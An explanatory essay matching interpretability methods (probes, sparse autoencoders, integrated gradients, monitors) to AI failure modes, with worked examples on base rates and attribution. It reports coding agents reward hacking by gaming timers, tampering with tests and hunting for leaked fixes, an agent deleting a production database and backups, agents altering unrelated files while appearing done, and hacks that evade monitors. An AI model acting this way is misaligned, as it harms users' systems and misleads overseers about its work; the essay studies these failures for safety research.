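# Matching interpretability methods to AI failure modes

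## The failures and the methods

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers design the procedure that adjusts them, and what the network computes results from that procedure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A model can therefore pass every test without its developer knowing what it relied on to pass them, which is why the field exists.

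Many safety researchers hope that examining a model's internals will catch failures that tests miss. But there are several kinds of failure and several kinds of interpretability method. A robot that blocks its own camera so that it sees no dirt has failed differently from one that breaks a vase on its way to the dirt, and a method that catches one of these failures may be useless for the other. Barez and colleagues organised their survey around the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" The answer probably depends on which failure and which method, so it helps to list both.

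### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning. A reward function scores each of the robot's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the only information the robot gets about what the designer intended.

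Side effects and reward hacking are faults of the objective. A side effect is harm that a system does to something outside its assigned goal while pursuing that goal. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so breaking the vase doesn't reduce it, and if the straight path is even slightly quicker, the robot will probably take it. A penalty for broken vases wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out a socket or damaging a wall, and nobody can write down a penalty for every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues expected such disruptions to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room tends to reflect what people want.

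Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured objective by exploiting its flaws, without doing what the designers wanted. If a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can disable its vision. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If it earns reward for using bleach, because robots that use more bleach have usually done more cleaning, it can pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a model relies on in place of what its designers care about. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

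Both faults start with a bad objective, but they differ in whether the task gets done. The robot that broke the vase did move the box, but it damaged something the reward left out. The robot with the bleach earned a high score while leaving the office dirty.

For language models, the reward often comes from a second neural network. Because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, developers collect people's judgements of sample outputs, train a reward model to score outputs as those people would, and use its scores to train the main model. The reward model is therefore also a proxy, and it is learned from data. Amodei and colleagues worried in 2016 that a learned reward function might give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs, which an agent could then find. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, groups learned rewards with benchmark scores because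 either can drift away from its target once someone optimises for it.

Unsafe exploration and distribution shift arise in learning and can occur even when the objective is right. A learner has to try things out, and some trials are disastrous. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot that does so may have no learned fault to discover, since it does the damage before it has learned anything about outlets. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. A robot that learned to clean offices may use the same strategies on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues were most concerned about silent errors, where the system makes a bad decision in unfamiliar surroundings without any sign of trouble.

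The remaining item, scalable oversight, is of a different kind. The designer knows what the robot should do but can't check it every time. For example, the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. The designer can check by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but can't ask about every piece of litter. Similarly, the real objective might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on each training example, so training uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

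Scalable oversight is a problem because the overseer has limited time to check the robot's work. Replacing the robot with another one wouldn't fix this, and interpretability can't detect the shortage because it isn't inside the robot. The shortage makes the objective's other faults worse, because a quick glance may miss both the broken vase and the hidden dirt that a thorough inspection would reveal. At best, interpretability gives the overseer more information than a glance would.

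### Right reward, wrong goal

Later researchers added a failure that the 2016 list does not separate out. In goal misgeneralisation, a system in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot accompanied the agent and always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

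The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong route. The agent followed it too, steering skilfully around the obstacles but repeatedly incurring penalties, even though its inputs included the rewards it was getting. The reward was correctly specified throughout and was given only for visiting the spheres in the correct order. But during training, following the partner had led to the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in order, and the agent learned to follow its partner.

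This case differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well while doing something its designers didn't want. The sphere agent behaved in an unwanted way too, but its score was very low.

Shah and colleagues also distinguished goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills under distribution shift, from failures in which it loses them. For example, when they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that the model's behaviour be consistent with some unintended goal. A model can meet it without containing any internal representation of a goal, so someone who looks inside the model for the wrong goal may not find one.

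### Current cases in coding agents

The old list has held up well. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt classic reinforcement-learning safety puzzles as text tasks to run them on current language models. Less artificial cases come from coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit software over many steps.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simple reward hack from November 2026. The researcher, who writes as peralice, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to make a piece of software faster. The task had known flaws, and peralice had raised the target so that the model could not easily reach it. The model did an unusual amount of its work outside the timed function. Moving work out of that function lowers the measured time even if the whole program gets no faster.

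This was one task in work that peralice called tentative, but the behaviour is widespread. Developers train coding agents largely on real bugs from public projects, with hidden tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. Several papers list the shortcuts this setup encourages. Those in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) include retrieving the original repair, tampering with the tests, and fitting the code to whichever tests are visible.

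Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models still look for an existing fix when none is available. Each model ran three times on each of 20 hard tasks from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Gui cut off network access and removed everything later than the bug from the project's history. Nearly every model still searched for a fix, mostly on the hardest tasks, and some searches extended beyond the project to the rest of the disk.

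These were only attempted reward hacks, since they could not earn any reward. Gui's explanation is that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. That seems plausible given the leaks reported elsewhere in this literature, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training. If the explanation is right, the two failures are also harder to separate, because the models learned the habit from a flawed reward and then carried it over to a place where it no longer earns reward, much like following the anti-expert.

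Measured rates of cheating vary a lot between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models tested in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A low measured rate is reassuring only if the graders catch most of the hacks. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) warns that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. This risk is one of the better reasons to examine a model's internals.

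The PocketOS incident is a strong example of a side effect. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the rental management platform's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. PC Gamer quoted the company's head, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an unrelated access token that permitted almost any action.

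The database had nothing to do with the job and was in the way. We can't tell from the incident reports whether the model represented, anywhere in its computation, that the volume held live data. In some other deletions, it seems more likely that the model didn't know what it was deleting. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a case involving junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders somewhere else.

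*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of user reports, found that 42% of this sort of damage fell outside the project the agent was working on. In 8% of the reports that made clear whether the user knew about the harm, the user did not. The true figure may well be higher, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while appearing to finish the job. A test of the finished task misses those changes, but comparing the files before and after would catch them without looking inside the model.

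### What each method takes in and returns

To turn an input into an output, a neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Activations change with every input, unlike the adjustable numbers that training fixes. White-box methods use a model's internals, including its activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Gui's study of what agents wrote and which commands they ran was black-box.

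Feature attribution estimates how much each part of a single input contributed to the output. If a reward model gave an answer a high score, the method might attribute most of that score to a flattering opening sentence.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one concept, which the researcher has to choose beforehand. Early probes looked for properties such as sentence length and syntactic category. For a coding agent, the concept might be "this action destroys data". Barez and colleagues urge caution in interpreting a positive result, because a model can encode information that it never uses.

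A researcher using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not have to choose which concept to look for in advance. An SAE is a second network that takes in a model's activations and represents them with a few active features out of many. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, but someone still has to work out which one. In an SAE, "feature" means a pattern in the activations, whereas in feature attribution it means a part of the input.

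Researchers use steering to test whether a concept affects what a model does. While the model runs, they add or subtract a direction in its activations, perhaps one that a probe or an SAE has linked to the concept, and observe whether the model's behaviour changes.

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A researcher could give it the activations from the moment before an agent deleted a volume and get back a sentence in ordinary English. The sentence is easy to read, but the verbalizer can be wrong.

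Training-data attribution identifies the training examples that contributed most to a given behaviour. Someone with access to the training data could use it to test Gui's explanation that leaky environments taught the models to go looking for the answer.

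## What it takes for a method to detect a failure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent has really fixed a bug, or has only copied the answers that the visible tests expect into the code. A probe might be able to tell, but four things have to be true for that to work:

1. The failure has a cause inside the model. Perhaps training rewarded the agent for passing visible tests, and it learned to aim at the tests.
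2. The cause leaves an internal signature, a pattern in the activations that appears when the agent copies answers and doesn't appear when it writes a real fix.
3. The method can read that signature. A probe needs labelled examples of both kinds of code, and access to a layer where they differ.
4. A control shows that the reading isn't an artefact. If the copied solutions in the probe's training examples were mostly shorter than the real fixes, the probe may just be detecting short code.

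The same reasoning applies to any pairing of a method with a failure, and it can fail at any step. The robot experimenting with a wet mop has no learned fault, so there is no cause for a method to find. In the Windows junctions case, a probe for "this will delete files somewhere else" would have no signature to detect if nothing in the agent's activations distinguished a junction from an ordinary folder.

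High accuracy is evidence that a probe detects something, but it takes more experiments to find out what that is and whether it is related to the failure.

### Encoded and used

A search for a concept in a model can have four results. The concept is encoded if the researcher can recover it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes what the model does. It is encoded but not used if the researcher can recover it but the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it. If the concept is not found, the model may lack it, or the researcher may have tried the wrong layer or too simple a probe.

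A probe can detect a property that a model encodes but doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on language tasks for which a property such as tense either mattered or didn't, and its probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

Testing for use requires an intervention. One option is amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe as deleting what the probe reads and watching what happens. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction the probe looks along, the researcher replaces *h* with

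*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and lets the model carry on. This removes everything in *h* that lies along *w*. If the model then does worse at its task, it was probably using that information. Another option is activation patching, in which the researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes to match.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and patching on a small image model that counts black shapes on a grid. In the middle layers, they copied the activations for one shape from a two-shape image into the same place in a one-shape image. That shape was in both images, but the model's count went from one to two. Probes on those same activations could not read the count precisely. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching the activations had no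 effect. This is a toy task, but it shows that a probe can miss information a model is using and can also find information the model isn't using.

Something similar happens in language models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied an existing truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to answer factual questions wrongly. They used an SAE to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

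Much of what this probe reads therefore has little effect on the answer. The features that did have an effect did not turn honesty on or off. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and the model got no more accurate.

There are also cases where a model seems to have the right information and fails to act on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* looked at trials where a model had picked the wrong answer from a list. A probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, against about 2% for guessing, according to the 2026 paper. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a medical example with the model Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear classifier on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the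 hazards. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.)

The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior. That subtraction doesn't really work, because an AUROC is not a percentage of hazards caught. A fairer comparison would set the classifier to the model's false-alarm rate and count the hazards each catches. The classifier has also learned from doctors' labels how to combine the information, and the model may never have combined it that way. There is probably a gap, but its size is unclear.

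A probe that detects a concept the model doesn't use may still work as an alarm, because an alarm only needs a signal that is present when the failure happens. Explaining or repairing the failure requires knowing what the model uses. Relying on an unused signal is also risky, because further training could presumably alter it without changing the model's behaviour, and the alarm would stop working without anyone noticing.

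It is also hard to show that a model doesn't use something. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may stay the same after a deletion because the model has a second copy of the information or another route to the same output.

### Findings where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

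Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe on the activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. They also cite earlier work in which saliency maps (a kind of feature attribution), SAEs and searches for circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) gave plausible-looking results on random networks.

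Their remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on random copies of it. Suppose there are *B* random copies, and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which measures how easily random computation could have produced the result, is then

(1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

Méloux and colleagues did this with 20 random copies. For sentiment, no layer of the trained BERT was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. A third test checked whether probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could read a place's location from its name. The final layers passed easily, so the control doesn't reject everything.

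But the test is coarse. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network does as well as the trained one by chance, the p-value rises to 0.095, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT's training added nothing, especially since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because a random network does contain information about the review, whereas the salmon's brain contained none about the photographs. Different words still produce different activations after random mixing, so a probe can probably pick up traces of "terrible" and "wonderful" and infer the sentiment from them. If so, the probe has found real information, but it came from the input and not from anything the model learned.

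If a probe on a network with random weights detects cheating almost as well as a probe on the real network, then the evidence was in the transcript, where a black-box monitor could have found it. A common check for a different artefact is to train a probe on random labels and see how much it can memorise.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network's behaviour equally well, and comparing it with a random network can't show which is right.

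### Flagging, diagnosing and ruling out

People use the word "detect" for three tasks that require very different amounts of evidence. Flagging a case means picking it out for someone to examine. Diagnosing it means finding out what caused it. Ruling out a failure means establishing that the model doesn't have it.

With deception, for example, Barez and colleagues say that a probe can flag a case, that interventions are then needed to check whether it was a false alarm, and that explaining why the model deceives takes a more thorough analysis. Mistakes are tolerable in flagging because someone will review the case, but a diagnosis needs evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

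Ruling out a failure is hardest because one counterexample anywhere in the model refutes the claim that the failure is absent. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, but the circuit could be in the other 70%. In another example, a team checks the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds nothing, but a feature it skipped because the description seemed harmless could still contribute to deception.

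SAEs and other simplified stand-ins for a model can reproduce its activations or outputs while computing them differently, so a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the model.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their analysis covered and word negative results accordingly. Someone can check the claim "We found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores", but not the broader claim "There is no deception circuit".

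That is good advice, but it's difficult to follow, because the 30% in the example is hypothetical and the survey assumes that someone could measure it. Black-box testing is slightly better in this respect, because the tester can at least say how much testing was done and what it establishes. If a failure occurs in 1 transcript in 10,000, a tester who reads 10,000 transcripts still has a 37% chance of seeing none. After about 30,000 transcripts with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This holds only for transcripts like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover a model that behaves differently in new situations.

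Barez and colleagues list confirming that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most require examining its internals, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also say that current interpretability methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. These methods therefore can't yet confirm that a capability is absent.

### Rare failures and false alarms

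When a failure is rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 contains the failure, and a detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million transcripts, 100 contain the failure, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 transcripts. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

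With base rate *p*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For a rare failure, precision is roughly *hp*/*f*, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the last few points of hit rate. Catching all 100 failures would still leave precision at about 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to nearly 50%.

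The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a failure is when judging how often a detector's alarms are correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict misbehaviour before it happens, accounts for this by reporting precision at a base rate of 8%. Many failures are rarer than that, so precision on them would be lower.

The same detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct where the failure is common. If its error rates stayed the same, about 96% of its alarms would be correct for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan found cheating in 18.6% of runs, and 43% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8%.

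Real detectors tend to be worse than the one in the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one with an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of runs and the threshold set to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% were. The share of correct alarms also depended heavily on the attack-free runs. With attacks at 2%, it was 11.7% when all the attack-free runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all hard cases that the detector was more likely to mistake for attacks. A false-alarm rate measured on easy examples is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in a deployment with many hard ones.

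A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many failures at the threshold it uses, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor for agents that combined activations with observable behaviour. On one dataset it had an AUROC of 0.957, but with false alarms limited to 5% it caught only 64% of cases, short of the 80% the researchers had required. On a second dataset, adding activations raised the hit rate by about 11 percentage points over observable behaviour alone.

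In monitoring, an alarm on a rare failure should usually trigger another check. In the worked example, the detector cuts a million transcripts to about 10,000 and keeps 95% of the failures, which is very useful if someone can examine that many. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. But two probes on the same activations would probably share many mistakes.

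Automatic blocking is harder to justify. If an agent takes 100 actions per task and a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt 63% of harmless tasks at least once (again assuming independent errors). A developer might accept wrongful stops on commands that delete a production database, but not on every command.

Audits have an advantage because the auditor chooses the transcripts. Setting up situations that make cheating tempting, like peralice's hard-to-reach speed target, raises the base rate of cheating, which makes the same detector far more useful. An audit also needs only one confirmed case to show that a model can fail in a given way. But the failure rate in such an audit is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

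Auditors detect failures less reliably when they don't know what kind to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), language models judged whether other models' outputs contained hidden intentions. Their precision collapsed when only 5% of the outputs did. When the judges weren't told which kind of intention to look for, most of them missed many real cases and, when hidden intentions were rare, raised mostly false alarms.

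### How much evidence the existing mappings have

Several researchers have tried to say which interpretability method suits which purpose. As early as 2021, a review of 70 recent papers criticized the lack of a common understanding of which explanation procedures answer which research questions. For instance, some papers on feature attribution didn't make clear whether they were explaining one trained model, a family of models, or the task itself.

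Things haven't improved much. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It labeled 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as formally defining what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

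Méloux and colleagues partly address the 2021 complaint with a table that pairs each family of methods with the question it is used to answer. For example, researchers use probing to find which labels go with which activations, and circuit discovery to find what the model outputs when they disable parts of it. The table helps people choose a method once they know what to ask about a failure, but it doesn't help them decide what to ask.

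Barez and colleagues come closer to a guide for safety work, with a table of six applications and the methods they consider promising for each:

| Application | Promising methods |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's internals while it runs | Probes, SAEs, circuit discovery |
| Auditing a model during evaluation | Behavioural evaluation, probes, automated auditing with language models |
| Shaping a model during training | Training-data attribution and filtering, training-time interventions, tracking changes over training, scaling-law analysis |
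| Editing misaligned knowledge | Knowledge editing, concept erasure, analysis of activations |
| Steering a running model | Steering vectors, prompting |
| Checking stated reasoning against the computation | Tests with altered inputs, circuit discovery, activation patching |

The table is a reasonable list of things to try, but it is organised by what a developer wants to do, so it groups together failures that need different methods. Reward hacking appears only as an example under auditing, next to planted backdoors, misaligned values and models that recognise when they are being tested, and the table lists the same methods for all of them. It omits side effects and gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates. Researchers have explored each method for the purpose listed, but an entry doesn't mean they have shown that it works.

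The entry for probes in audits also seems to conflict with another table in the survey, which lists judging a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probes. The two are compatible if a probe only prompts an investigation and other evidence settles it, but a reader who saw only the table of applications might not realise that.

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed map. It surveys nearly 70 works in a table, with a row for each work and coloured cells for the harms it addresses, the interpretation methods it uses and the safety measures it supports. A reader can use the table to find, say, a paper that applies probing and steering to hallucination, but the cells record only that such a paper exists. The survey makes no quantitative comparisons, and Lee and colleagues warn that readers might rely too heavily on certain techniques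 as a result.

Coverage is also uneven. Lee and colleagues found that very few circuit studies deal with real safety problems, and that studies that retrained models after removing bad data had used small, non-generative models and problems unrelated to safety. Their survey covers four harms: hallucination, jailbreaks and harmful content, bias, and privacy leaks. They don't cover reward hacking or side effects, and they deliberately leave out robustness to distribution shift, which they treat as a matter of general performance.

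## Feature attribution and reliance on a proxy

A reward model that favours long answers can do well on most tests, because long answers are often better. Feature attribution is supposed to reveal this reliance on a proxy even when test results don't, by tracing most of a score to something the developers don't care about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a well-known case in which earlier researchers used attribution to show that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow in the background.

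Of the failures described so far, reliance on a proxy looks like the best match for attribution, because the fault is in how the output depends on the input, which attribution tries to measure.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly and the rest stays fixed. Its weakness is that it only describes inputs very close to the actual one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a whole range of inputs. The attribution for part *i* of the input is

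IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

*F* is the model's output, such as a reward, and *x* is the actual input. The baseline *x*′ is an input that represents the absence of whatever *x* contains, such as a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The fraction in square brackets is the gradient at each point on that line, and the integral averages it. The factor in front multiplies this average by how far part *i* moves between the baseline and the input.

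Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral. The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

Suppose a reward model computes

*r* = 2 × quality + 3 × length

and scores an answer with quality 1 and length 2. The baseline is zero for both. The gradient is 2 for quality and 3 for length everywhere on the line, so the attributions are 1 × 2 = 2 for quality and 2 × 3 = 6 for length. They add up to 8, which is the reward. Three quarters of the score came from length, and a developer who saw this would know that something was wrong.

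Now suppose the score is min(length, 1), which rises with length up to 1 and then stays flat. At length 2, the gradient is 0 because a slightly longer answer scores no higher. The plain gradient therefore attributes none of the score to length, even though length produced all of it. Between lengths 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the change in length, 2, and attributes the full score of 1 to length. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function, written differently, to argue against plain gradients.

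The attributions depend on the baseline. If the developer in the first example had chosen a baseline with quality 0 and length 2, length would have received an attribution of zero, because the answer and the baseline would have had the same length. Neither choice is a mistake. The original baseline compares the answer with an empty page, and this one compares it with a worthless answer of equal length.

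Reasonable methods can also disagree. If the score is min(quality, length), with quality at 1, length at 3 and the baseline again at zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to quality. The Shapley method, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual values, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

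A real reward model receives text as input, not measures of quality and length. The text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model represents each token with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers calculate an attribution for every number in an embedding and add these up to get the token's attribution. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used this procedure, with 50 steps along the line, to find which words led Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test instead of real use.

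### Rewards learned from games

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied attribution to reward models, as far as they knew for the first time. They trained neural networks to predict the true reward in simple games, using examples of expert play. This should be easier than learning from people's judgements, which are noisy and often biased. They used plain gradients for a small grid and occlusion maps for Atari games. An occlusion map shows how much blurring each region of the picture changes the predicted reward. They also tried integrated gradients, which performed poorly in this setting.

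In the grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The learned reward function took two images as input, one from before a move and one from after. The game's code located the goal in the first image and checked whether the agent covered it in the second, but the gradients showed that the learned function was sensitive mainly to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it only checked whether a goal was still visible there, and gave a reward if none was.

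They tested the guess with handmade pictures. When they removed the goal, the function returned about 1 instead of the correct 0. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, it returned about 0 instead of the correct 1. With many goals on the grid, it returned a negative number.

The function trained to predict reward in Seaquest, an Atari game, depended most on the score display. The display updates at the same moment as the reward, so the function could predict the reward from changes in those pixels alone. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the function trained on that game depended mostly on the position of the ball.

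The maps correctly predicted what would happen to the rewards when the researchers removed the score display. The Breakout predictions stayed the same, and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. But the maps did not predict how well an agent trained on those rewards would play:

| Game | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
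| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

In Seaquest, the learned reward produced 41% of the true reward's return with the score shown and 58% with it removed. In Breakout, where the map had shown no apparent problem, the figure fell from 39% to 35%. The table has no error bars, so small differences shouldn't count for much, but removing the score clearly didn't ruin the Seaquest reward.

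With goals in both corners of the grid, the learned function gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. These values are wrong, but an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

Michaud and colleagues explain that attribution treats all changes in the output as equally important, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on how outcomes compare. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but not the best strategy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes might change the numbers only slightly, yet lead the agent to pursue a different outcome.

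The maps therefore raised false alarms about robustness, but the proxies they revealed were real and could cause failures in other settings. If the grid contained an object that destroyed all the goal blocks, the learned reward would encourage an agent to go to that object, even though doing so would earn nothing from the true reward. This would be reward hacking, and the developer could have discovered the flaw before training the agent.

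### Reward models for language

The best-known proxy in language reward models is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence for it from the earliest work on training language models with human preferences to the present. It probably comes from the training data, where the answers people chose tend to be longer. Reward models also give higher scores to answers that agree with the user or sound confident, and some models' scores change with an answer's position, extra whitespace or invented supporting details.

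Much of the evidence for these biases comes from simpler methods than attribution. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. These counts are easy to compute, but a correlation between length and reward is hard to interpret, since a longer answer may also be a better one. The correlation can also persist after correction. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction raised the rank correlation between one reward model's scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark that differed from the data the correction was based on.

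Some researchers do attribute reward scores to individual tokens, but they do it to reward each token separately during training. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in reward when a meaningless token replaces it. Calculating this directly would take one run of the reward model per token, so they approximate it by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the embeddings of the original token and its replacement. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does something similar with the verdicts of a language model acting as a judge.

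A developer could presumably use the same calculations to check whether a reward model rewards flattery. But unlike integrated gradients, both methods use the gradient at a single point. If the score has levelled off there, as min(length, 1) does once length passes 1, they would attribute none of it to length. And if the reward model does rely on a proxy, training on these attributions would direct the reward to the words that exploit the proxy.

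Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, attributes rewards to components inside the model instead of to words. A reward model typically ends by combining its final activations *h* into one number,

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* and *b* are fixed after training. Because *h* is the sum of what the model's components have contributed, the reward splits exactly into one share per component. Nadaf compared these shares with the changes in reward that he measured by activation patching between a better and a worse answer. He did this for two reward models on about 695 pairs of answers each. If the shares had identified the components that mattered, the two rankings would have agreed. Their average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

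This kind of attribution differs from scoring words, so the result may not apply to word scores. But it shows that attributions can add up exactly and still be a poor guide to causes. One likely reason is that other components compensate when one changes.

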